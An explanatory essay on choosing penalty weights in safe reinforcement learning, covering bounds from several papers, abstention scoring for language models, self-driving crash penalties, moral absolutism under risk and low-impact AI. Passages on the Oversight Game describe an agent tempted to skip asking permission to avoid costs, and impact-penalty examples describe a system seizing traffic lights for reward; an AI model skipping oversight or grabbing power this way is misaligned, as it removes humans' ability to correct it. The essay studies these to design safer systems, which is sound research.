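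A positive constant has the opposite effect. In standard simulations, walking robots receive an "alive bonus" for every step they stay upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their tests so that the task reward would not already encode the safety objective.

### Using the bound in training

Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a training algorithm. The agent learns several models of how its surroundings respond, simulates short runs with them, and trains on real and simulated steps together. After each episode, it recomputes λ from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen. They tested the algorithm on a simulated hopper, cheetah, ant and humanoid, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. Failure meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head.

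Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or better than those of several safe methods that don't learn a model, with a fraction of the violations. With λ = 0, it learned about as efficiently but failed more often. It helps that failures happen quickly here, since the formula requires only a modest weight at H = 10.

But the guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested. Their theorem for learned models assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst state in the set. In the experiments, the agent averaged over its models. Planning for the worst state had worked less well, probably because it discouraged exploration. They also did not know the true H. They tried 5 and 10, and 10 worked slightly better. A longer horizon would be safer in theory, but errors in a learned model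 compound with every simulated step.

Later papers build on the framework. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of terminal penalty for unsafe trajectories. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The adapted argument determines how far training must lower the estimated reward of unsafe actions for safe ones to rank higher.

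### The viability kernel

The bound above allows for the worst case, in which a safe agent earns r_min for ever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the value that the best safe behaviour achieves. It starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure for ever. For the car, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. Once a system leaves the kernel, it fails in finite time whatever it does.

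They ask when a one-off penalty λ for failing gives the same behaviour as a strict ban. They prove that if the time from leaving the kernel to failing never exceeds T steps, there is a finite threshold for λ above which every optimal controller stays in the kernel and earns as much as any safe controller can. This is an exact penalty applied to whole trajectories. Raising λ further lowers the value of states outside the kernel but doesn't affect states inside it, because an optimal controller that starts inside never leaves.

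In discrete time, the threshold is

(A + B/γ − V_min) / γ^T

where

- A is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect between leaving the kernel and failing,
- B is the largest possible reward on a step that leads outside the kernel minus the smallest possible reward on a step that leads into it,
- V_min is the value of the worst state in the kernel, assuming the best safe behaviour from there.

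A high V_min lowers the threshold, so the weight can be smaller if every safe state offers decent prospects. As before, dividing by γ^T makes the threshold grow exponentially with T, the number of steps failure takes. The penalty must therefore be very large if the agent's discount horizon is short compared with T.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it drives along the shelf and nothing once it reaches the far end. They deliberately reward it for falling. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the floor and breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward t units away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ gives later rewards more weight.

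For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and τ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 13.7 if it takes 2, and 295 if it takes 5. Slowing the fall doesn't make the robot safer, but it makes the necessary penalty much larger, because the robot collects reward for longer while falling and the crash comes later.

If one doomed state leads to another, the designer should therefore penalise the earlier one. In the shelf example, that means penalising the robot for going over the ledge rather than for hitting the floor.

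Making the agent more patient also keeps the penalty from fading, but it lowers the threshold only up to a point. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.3 at τ = 2, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. A more patient agent counts more of the crash penalty, but also more of the cost of the long drive to the far end of the shelf.

### How the task reward raises the threshold

The reward can make the weight much harder to set. Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6 and tried several reward functions for reaching the same orbit.

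If the satellite earns 1 for sitting exactly at the target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. A doomed satellite can't sit at the target, so failing never earns more reward than staying safe.

Designers rarely use a reward this sparse, because an agent may take very long to find it by chance. They often reward the agent for getting close instead. When the satellite earned 1 for being within a distance of 1 from the target, at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. A satellite could collect this reward while passing the target too fast to avoid failing later. In a third version, the satellite lost 1 for moving fast and a little more for using its thruster. Some safe states then had lower rewards than some states from which failure was unavoidable, and the penalty had to be at least 136.

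In both cases the reward at each step was only about 1 in size. The per-step range of r determines the weight needed in a one-step problem, but it is a poor guide here. It matters more whether the agent can earn reward in states from which it can no longer recover, or has to accept losses to stay safe. A designer who removes the rewards in those unrecoverable states may be able to use a much smaller λ.

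### Where the finite threshold breaks down

The theorem needs an upper limit on the time to failure, which some models lack. For example, a motor holding up a pole may be too weak to lift it beyond a certain angle. Just past that angle, the pole is bound to fall, but it starts to move more slowly the closer it is to that angle. In the mathematical model, the fall can take arbitrarily long, so γ^T can be arbitrarily small and the formula gives no finite weight. Massiani and colleagues point out that smooth models of this kind often predict much longer delays than those observed in real systems, and that a discretised model with finitely many states always has a limit.

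The theorem also covers only deterministic systems in which failure is banned completely. A complete ban removes every action that leads out of the kernel, which leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem inside it. A problem with a failure budget above zero doesn't reduce to an unconstrained one in this way, so Massiani and colleagues consider penalties alone ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

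They expect the result to carry over to systems with random disturbances if there is a set of states in which the controller can prevent failure under any disturbance. If there is no such set, every policy has some risk of failure, and they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

The proof also doesn't establish whether the result holds for neural networks, because it relies on the values inside and outside the kernel being independent. When a network estimates both with the same parameters, a very low value on one side of the boundary can lower the estimates on the other. Most agents trained today use such networks.

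### When outcomes are random

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random outcomes. They call an action unsafe if it leads to eventual failure with probability at least p, even when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. They assume that every unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of the resulting conditions on λ has qγ^H − p in its denominator, so it gives a usable weight only if qγ^H is greater than p.

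Suppose that p is 1 per cent, q is 50 per cent, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. At H = 10, the weight per step must exceed 1.24, compared with 0.11 when outcomes are certain. At H = 500, qγ^H is 0.33 per cent, which is less than p, so no weight satisfies the condition.

Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can never exceed p, which would make the divisor negative every time. That is true if some unsafe action lies exactly at the limit, with a failure probability of p. The bound is therefore useful only in systems with a gap, where every action is either quite safe or very dangerous. If two actions have failure probabilities of 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, the difference is so small that a weight can do little to separate them.

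In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) handle randomness by counting a policy as safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, even if that isn't zero. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are, and they bound it using the environment's diameter and controllability.

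The diameter measures how long an episode can last. Here, take it to be the longest expected episode among deterministic policies that eventually finish. Controllability measures how far the choice of policy affects the risk, so take it to be the smallest non-zero difference between two policies' probabilities of failing. If the range of rewards includes zero, a riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × diameter in task reward, and it raises the probability of failure by at least the controllability. A penalty is therefore large enough if

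λ > (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

This has the same form as the dominance formula, except that the diameter converts the reward range per step into a range per episode, and controllability replaces the smallest cost of a violation.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes, in episodes of up to 20 steps. It can take a short path beside a lava pit, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping in, or a longer path with no risk. The bound on the weight is 1 × 20/0.1 = 200. If the chance of slipping is 1 per cent, the bound rises to 2,000. Any finite weight is too small if the chance of slipping is low enough.

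An agent can behave safely even when the weight is below this bound, as a short corridor shows. The corridor has a door at the left end, a stairwell at the right end and three cells in between, and the robot again loses 1 per step. The longest episode takes 3 steps and the robot fully controls where it ends up, so the bound is 3.

In the cell next to the door, the robot can leave in one step or fall down the stairs after three. It uses the door even if λ is zero, because the door is nearer. In the cell next to the stairs, the distances are reversed, and the robot needs a penalty above 2 to choose the door. Neither position requires the full 3 with these rewards, but the bound has to allow for other rewards within the same range, such as one that deducts nothing for steps towards the stairs.

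Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound for the Minmax penalty. They also show that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. Alessandroni and colleagues found the same for the smallest sufficient weight in QUBO problems.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

In practice, the agent in *ROSARL* estimates a penalty from the values it learns during training. In a grid with a lava pit, it learned either the short path or the longer, safer one, depending on how often its moves went wrong. In Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the agent learned safer policies than the methods they compared it with. It still reached its goals when it could do so safely.

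Part of that gap may reflect different goals. They note that earlier work on constrained training usually allowed a large cost budget, such as 25, and generally failed to minimise the risk when the budget was zero. A method that always minimises risk has an advantage when failure rates are compared, but a designer who accepts a budget of 25 may not want to give up reward to reduce risk further.

The group has since simplified the method. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference between them as the penalty. A state's value is the total reward the agent expects from then on, so this range includes the accumulated reward that a one-step range leaves out. The method works with any standard training algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The paper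 reports safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

However, the rule is a heuristic because it does not divide by controllability. Suppose the values range over 20, and a short cut saves the robot five steps at a 10 per cent risk of falling into the lava. With a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is only 2, so the short cut still looks better. The value estimates include expected penalties, so repeated failures can lower the bottom of the range and raise the penalty, which may correct the mistake. But the robot has to fall in first, and in a state where failure is certain, each increase in the penalty can lead to another.

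### How large penalties slow learning

In theory, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm, but a learning agent violates constraints by mistake early in training, and the penalty applies to those violations as well as to deliberate ones.

Suppose the delivery robot can earn 10 by crossing a narrow bridge. At first it falls off on 5 per cent of its crossings, but with practice it would stop falling. At λ = 11, an early crossing has an expected utility of 10 − 0.55 = 9.45, so the robot keeps crossing and improves. At λ = 1,000, the expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40, so the robot stays in the depot and never gets the practice. A skilled robot would earn 10 per crossing at either weight.

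Experiments up to 2024 found this trade-off. When Thomas and colleagues set λ by hand instead of computing it, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent's total reward rose more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty in a simple chain of states and recorded how often the agent failed and how long it took to learn. Penalties that were too small could leave the agent behaving unsafely, and overly large penalties could lengthen training.

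A moderate penalty can also improve the task reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compared penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for breaking a constraint in ordinary training. A penalty of 0.1 gave the highest return, which the reported margins imply was about 5 per cent more than with no penalty. The paper mainly proposed training with a safety filter, a program that corrects unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, and penalising the agent for needing correction. It tested weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for this second penalty, and the agent learned fastest with 10.

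The best weight varies a lot from task to task. Thomas and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 when tuning the methods they compared with their own. For Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, they chose a weight of 10 for three of the four robots and 1 for the ant. For a Lagrangian-based method, they chose a parameter of 1,000 for the hopper and the cheetah, and 1 for the other two.

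*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Its method also uses a safeguard to correct unsafe actions, and trains a separate network to estimate the penalties for them. On two of the four tasks, including balancing a pendulum, learning was stable with every penalty factor tried. A task with a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, needed the higher factors. But a low factor worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal. In that task, the actions that look best are usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies at the edge of what the safeguard permits. A strong penalty plausibly drives the agent away from the region it has to learn about.

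*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents given fixed penalties of 1 and 1,000 per violation. For the quadrotor, these agents started from a policy that had already learned to follow a flight path through ordinary training, because starting from scratch risked poor early exploration. A heavy penalty is less likely to hinder learning when the drone can already fly.

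## What risks does a finite weight still allow?

A weight that satisfies the dominance condition rules out violations that are certain to happen, but an agent that maximises expected utility will still accept a violation that is unlikely enough. It multiplies the penalty by the chance of incurring it. If an act adds Δ to the expected reward and carries a probability p of one unit of cost, the agent takes it when Δ is greater than pλ, which means

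p < Δ/λ

Choosing a weight therefore also means choosing a tolerated probability of harm, and that probability grows with the gain on offer.

At λ = 11, the delivery robot never takes a route on which it is certain to break a vase. But the short cut earns 6 more than the careful route, so the robot takes it whenever the chance of a breakage is below 6/11 (about 55 per cent). A designer who wants the robot to refuse any risk above one in a thousand for that gain needs a weight of 6,000. If a customer then offers a bonus that makes the short cut earn 600 more than the careful route, the same weight allows a risk of up to 10 per cent.

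Economists do this division in the other direction. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000, the implied value of preventing one death is $10 million. A designer who sets λ fixes a similar exchange rate, even without calculating it.

### The rule for answering or abstaining

Question answering is a simple case. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. A system that is right with probability q expects q − λ(1 − q) from answering, so it should answer only if

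q > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 calls for more than 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 9 for more than 90 per cent, and a penalty of 99 for more than 99 per cent. (The tolerated chance of error is 1/(1 + λ) instead of 1/λ because a wrong answer also forfeits the point for a right one.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, want tests of language models to use this rule. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) for each mistake. Putting λ = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives back exactly t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

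The size of the penalty can change which model ranks higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With no penalty, o4-mini leads by two points per hundred questions. A penalty λ above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the order. At λ = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both below the zero that a model would get by abstaining every time.

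### Whether language models apply a stated penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rule when the prompt states the penalty. They gave ten models from 2025 questions from school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a set of very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, deducted λ for a wrong answer, and asked the model to state its confidence. λ went up to 100, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure.

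The models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, and telling them to abstain when they weren't confident enough made almost no difference. The table shows five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which keeps them between −1 and 1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
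|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models would have scored higher on these questions by acting on their stated confidence, so that confidence contained useful information they didn't use. But all ten would still have scored below zero. Their stated confidence was also far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.84, where 0 is perfect.

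The share of decisions that fit the rule is a poor measure of caution, because a model that answers everything fits the rule whenever it reports high enough confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of the ten models, 62 per cent, but scored worse than the DeepSeek model whose share was 12 per cent.

In other experiments, models responded more to the stakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it abstained. With no threshold in the instructions, the model was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of about 39 per cent, which is the optimal cut-off for a penalty of 0.63. When the instructions gave a threshold, the model gave its confidence too little weight, with a one-point rise in confidence offsetting only about a two-thirds-point rise in the threshold.

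Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In Moon's own experiments on twelve versions of small open models, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent, equivalent to raising λ from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the penalty.

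Training only partly helped. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain correctly at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. It then answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent threshold but only 17 per cent at 30 per cent, a threshold it had not been trained on and where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds removed that reversal. But adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 75 per cent made both versions answer more than nine questions in ten.

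The formula p < Δ/λ applies to a system that maximises U. A system given a penalty in its prompt may not do that, so the designer cannot calculate the tolerated risk from the size of the penalty. These tests cover factual questions and mostly small or older models, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

### From a crash penalty to a crash rate

When a system does maximise its reward function, a designer can work out before training how much risk that function allows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) do this for self-driving cars by comparing three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. They find the probability of success at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected total reward, then convert it into kilometres driven per crash.

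Suppose a car scores 1 per kilometre driven, loses λ in a crash, and scores 0 if it stays parked. At λ = 100, driving breaks even with staying parked when the car averages one crash per 100 kilometres. In general, the break-even distance is λ divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who would rather leave the car parked than have it crash more than once in 500,000 kilometres therefore needs a weight of 500,000.

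Knox and colleagues applied the test to published work. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten in detail, and could calculate the scores for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. (In the example above, that happens at any λ below 5, because the reward for half a trip then exceeds the penalty.) Even under the strictest of the nine, a car was acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply.

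The way designers chose the weights probably explains much of this. Researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they designed the reward function, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A weight that works well for training may not match anyone's view of acceptable risk. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes the basic collision penalty as a number set by hand, though some designs increase it with the speed of impact.

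One reason to set the collision weight low is that a realistic penalty could teach an unskilled car never to move, much as a heavy penalty kept the delivery robot off the bridge. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they think the reward function should state the real risk tolerance and training should handle the problem separately, by starting from a competent policy or by raising the collision weight gradually to its true value. This seems right to me, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the final weight reflects a judgement about safety or was chosen to make learning easier.

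### The margin behind a guarantee of complete safety

Some designers want to tolerate no risk at all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a condition under which a finite weight is supposed to achieve this. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks for permission, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the act or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Their shared reward falls by λ for each unsafe act, by c_ask each time the agent asks, and by c_over each time the human oversees. They may therefore be tempted to skip asking and overseeing to avoid the last two deductions.

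Suppose every policy that isn't completely safe has a probability of at least η of committing an unsafe act at some point. Overman and Bayati's theorem says that the best policy is then completely safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

A safe policy costs at most (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), the total for asking and overseeing at every step forever. An unsafe policy might save all of that, but it incurs an expected penalty that the paper puts at λη or more, and the weight λ is large enough that this penalty exceeds the saving.

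If the two costs sum to 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the possible saving is 50. λ must then exceed 5,000 when η = 0.01, and 50 million when η = 0.000001.

The margin η excludes policies that are almost safe. It is a fact about the environment and the available policies, so the designer can't simply choose a convenient value. If skipping one check carries a one-in-a-billion chance of harm and no other risk, η is at most one in a billion, and the required weight is 50 billion. Random policies cause a further difficulty, because an agent that skips a necessary check with a small enough probability can bring its total risk as close to zero as it likes. No positive η covers all such policies. (With finitely many states and actions, applying the margin to deterministic policies avoids this, since some deterministic policy is always among the best.)

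The proof also doesn't account for the discounting of late penalties. Suppose one supervised step at the start lowers reward by 0.5 but prevents an unsafe act that would otherwise certainly happen 500 steps later. Here η = 1, so the formula requires a weight above 50, but at λ = 51 and γ = 0.99 the discounted penalty is only 0.34, less than the 0.5 lost to supervision. If violations always come within T steps, dividing by γ^T corrects this bound too.

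Overman and Bayati tested the game in a small grid with lava, using λ = 50 and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero during training. Even without the correction for delay, the formula covers a weight of 50 only if η is above 0.4. They measured violations over 50 runs at a time, far too few to detect the tiny risks that the margin has to exclude.

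In the second experiment, language models played both roles in simulated office and household tasks. In one task, the penalty was 6 for each supervised step and 40 for giving the wrong people access to a house. If we ignore effects on later steps, supervision is worth its penalty only when the risk is above 6/40, or 15 per cent. An ideal maximiser would therefore accept a 10 per cent chance of admitting strangers without supervision. The experiment didn't show this because the risky steps all had much higher chances of harm.

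### When tiny risks block useful acts

Raising λ until the tolerated risk looks negligible makes the agent too cautious. At λ = 1,000,000, an added risk of 0.00001 carries an expected penalty of 10, which is enough to block an act worth 1. The delivery robot's careful route earns 4 more than staying in the depot, so the robot drives only if the trip adds less than four in a million to the chance of a breakage, and few real journeys are that safe.

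The comparison depends on how much risk setting off adds. If the vases are just as likely to break in the depot, setting off adds no risk and the robot goes. An agent with a huge weight therefore moves towards whatever option it believes to be safest, which isn't always standing still, and will give up almost any amount of reward to do so. At this weight, removing a risk of one in 100,000 is worth 10, a full day's reward, so the robot could spend the whole day rechecking its brakes.

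The robot's estimates of such small risks are also unlikely to be accurate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a route's risk is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million trips without a breakage. An estimate that is off by one in 100,000 shifts the route's utility by as much as the entire range of the reward.

A weight between the extremes may not match what the designer wants either. Suppose the robot should accept a risk of one in 100,000 for a gain of 1, but refuse a risk of one in 10,000 for any gain up to 100. The first requirement needs λ below 100,000 and the second needs λ above 1,000,000, so no single weight meets both. The designer wants the same limit on probability whatever the gain, and a fixed weight on a linear reward can't provide that.

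### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have argued over the same choice in ethics. An absolutist holds that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. This rule is clear enough when the facts are known, but most acts carry only some chance of being forbidden.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them, but the absolute prohibition on killing innocent people forbids it if he is innocent. The absolutist therefore has to say how sure the shooter must be that the skier means to kill them before shooting is permissible.

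An infinite weight on killing the innocent gives no useful answer, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. A one-in-a-billion chance that the skier is innocent then counts as heavily as near certainty. The absolutist could instead rank options by their risk of killing an innocent person and use everything else only to break ties, which is a lexicographic ordering. This distinguishes large risks from small ones, but the smallest difference in risk still overrides any benefit. If the prohibition applied only when the shooter was certain, it would almost never apply, because people are almost never certain.

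The remaining option is a threshold, such as permitting the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith add a second skier, who threatens ten other people on another slope. If each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the risk from each shot is below the threshold. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, which is above it. The absolutist therefore seems to permit each shot but prohibit taking both.

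Michael Huemer (2010) generalises the problem in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. He argues that theories which give one kind of reason infinite priority over another may be irrelevant to real decisions, be absurdly demanding, or permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the prohibition protects individuals. Each skier has a claim against being shot on weak evidence, and shooting one doesn't weaken the evidence against the other. On this view, there is no reason to add the two risks together. The reply helps less when the same person bears the risk repeatedly. If a robot passes the same pedestrian a hundred times, with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of hitting her each time, it stays below a 1 per cent threshold on every trip but has about a 60 per cent chance of hitting her at least once.

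Applying the threshold to a whole course of action avoids that result. This resembles the limit in a constrained MDP on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. But then whether today's trip is permissible depends on the risks the robot has already taken and will take later. Someone also has to decide whether one course of action covers a day, a working life, or everything a company's robots do.

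A finite weight with a linear reward avoids the inconsistency of allowing each of two acts alone but forbidding both together. If two independent acts each gain more than their expected penalty, so does the pair, as long as the cost counts every violation. But this works by letting the total harm allowed grow with the total gain, which is what the absolutist objects to.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach (2019) defend a form of absolutism about the value of outcomes, for example the view that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. They argue that an absolutist can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory if the total badness of headaches has an upper limit. Suppose this total approaches 1 as the number of headaches grows, and a death has a badness of 1,000. Then no number of headaches outweighs a certain death,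 but preventing enough of them can justify a risk of death below one in a thousand.

This has the same structure as a bounded reward with a weight that satisfies dominance. The bound limits the tolerated risk because no gain can exceed the reward's range. The drawback is that each further headache has to count for less as the total grows, so how much it matters to relieve one person's headache depends on how many other people have one.

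The total risk allowed also depends on the period the reward covers. With rewards between 0 and 10 and λ = 10 million, no gain can justify more than a one-in-a-million risk of breaking a vase. If the reward covers a robot's whole working life, so does that limit. If the reward restarts each day, the robot may take that risk every day, and a fleet of 10,000 robots could break three or four vases a year without any of them exceeding its daily limit.

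## How should the weight on side effects be set?

The calculations so far have assumed that the cost term counts every violation that matters, but nobody can list them all. One response is to penalize the agent for its overall impact on the world instead. Useful acts also have an impact, so the weight has to be low enough to allow small impacts and high enough to prevent large ones.

### A general charge for impact

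In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed giving an AI system the utility function U = r − λc, which they write as u − μR. The reward r scores a goal such as filtering spam. The cost c measures how different the world is from one in which the system never switched on. To make that outcome possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

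They want r to have a maximum, as dominance requires, and they want it to be fairly easy to get close to that maximum. The cost should have no maximum, so that more impact always means a larger deduction.

Suppose a delivery system can earn a reward between 0 and 10 a day. An ordinary round earns 9 and has an impact of 1. Taking control of the city's traffic lights earns 10 and has an impact of 100. The round scores higher than doing nothing at any weight λ below 9, and higher than taking the lights at any λ above (10 − 9)/(100 − 1), or about 0.01. The designer can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred and still get the right behaviour. If the round earned only 1, taking the lights would add 9 to the reward instead of 1, and the range would shrink to between 0.09 and 1. If the round earned 9 but reward had no maximum and taking the lights earned 1,000, no weight would work. The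 system would take the lights at any λ below 10 and do nothing above that.

All this depends on how the designer measures impact. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures describes the world with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and c is the most that switching the system on changes the probability of any cell. The hope is that a system can't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables.

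A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this particular measure does have a maximum. It can also be tiny when the change is drastic. Suppose the world would have ended up in one of a million equally likely cells, and the system moves it into one of a million different ones. Each probability changes by one in a million, so with rewards between 0 and 10, λ would have to exceed 10 million to prevent the change. Adding up the differences over all cells would avoid this, since the total here is 2, the highest possible. (Armstrong and Levinstein do mention that softer versions of the formula could work.)

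### Lowering the weight from a high start

An obvious way to find λ is to start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this procedure and doubt that it is safe.

One of their objections is that nobody knows how fast to lower the weight. The designer might take a million steps while the system stays idle, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. They consider their other objection more fundamental: a useful range may not exist. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI system had acted, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI. If every act has a large impact, the system can only do nothing or have a large impact. (Ranking low impact strictly above the task would make it do nothing.)

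The delivery system has both problems when the numbers are less convenient. Suppose the ordinary round earns 1 with an impact of 1, and taking the traffic lights earns 10 with an impact of 10.5. In the last two columns of the table, any act also attracts public attention, which adds 20 to its impact. Doing nothing always scores 0.

| λ | Round | Traffic lights | Round, with attention | Traffic lights, with attention |
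|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.10 | −1.55 | −22.10 | −23.55 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −19.16 | −19.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −17.90 | −17.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 6.85 | −5.30 | 0.85 |

Without the attention, the round is the best choice only when λ is between about 0.95 and 1. A designer who lowers λ from 1.1 straight to 0.9 skips that range, and the first thing the system does is take the traffic lights. With the attention, the round is never the best choice. Taking the lights beats doing nothing once λ falls below about 0.33. The round beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.05, where taking the lights scores much higher.

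The dominance condition suggests how large the steps can be. According to the threshold in TurnTrout's post, no catastrophic plan can beat doing nothing while λ is above the reward range divided by the smallest impact of any catastrophe. A useful plan beats doing nothing once λ is below that plan's reward divided by its impact. Suppose the useful plan earns half the maximum reward and every catastrophe has at least 100 times its impact. The useful plan then becomes worthwhile at a weight at least 50 times the weight at which any catastrophe does, so a designer who lowers λ by halving it at each step will try a weight between the two. For the round and the traffic lights without attention, the same calculation gives a factor of 1/10 × 10.5 = 1.05, which allows steps of just under 5 per cent. However, the designer needs to know these ratios in advance, including the impact of catastrophes that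 nobody has seen.

To get around the second objection, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the intended effect out of c. Suppose the system's only job is to send a message. The designer compares the world in which the system sent it with a world in which a random generator happened to send the same message. The message then adds nothing to c, but any other influence the system has on the world still does. λ can stay very high without preventing the system from sending the message, but c gives no protection if the message itself is dangerous.

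A narrower version exempts only success from the penalty. Suppose the system picks one stock out of a thousand, and a year later its owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. A random pick would win one time in a thousand. The penalty is based on the difference between the world in which the system's pick won and the world in which a random pick won, so it covers side effects but not the success of the pick.

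They also describe splitting a task between two systems. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, for example, one system calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each evaluates its output only for worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so sending the right coordinate has almost no impact. The method fails if the systems can observe each other, because each then has to act as if a system it can see running were switched off.

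### Relative reachability

Later work defined c precisely enough to run experiments. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how many situations the agent puts out of reach. If the agent can get from one state to another in N steps at best, the reachability of the second state is γ^N. It is zero if the agent can't get there at all. The cost is

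c = the average, over all states, of the reachability lost compared with a baseline
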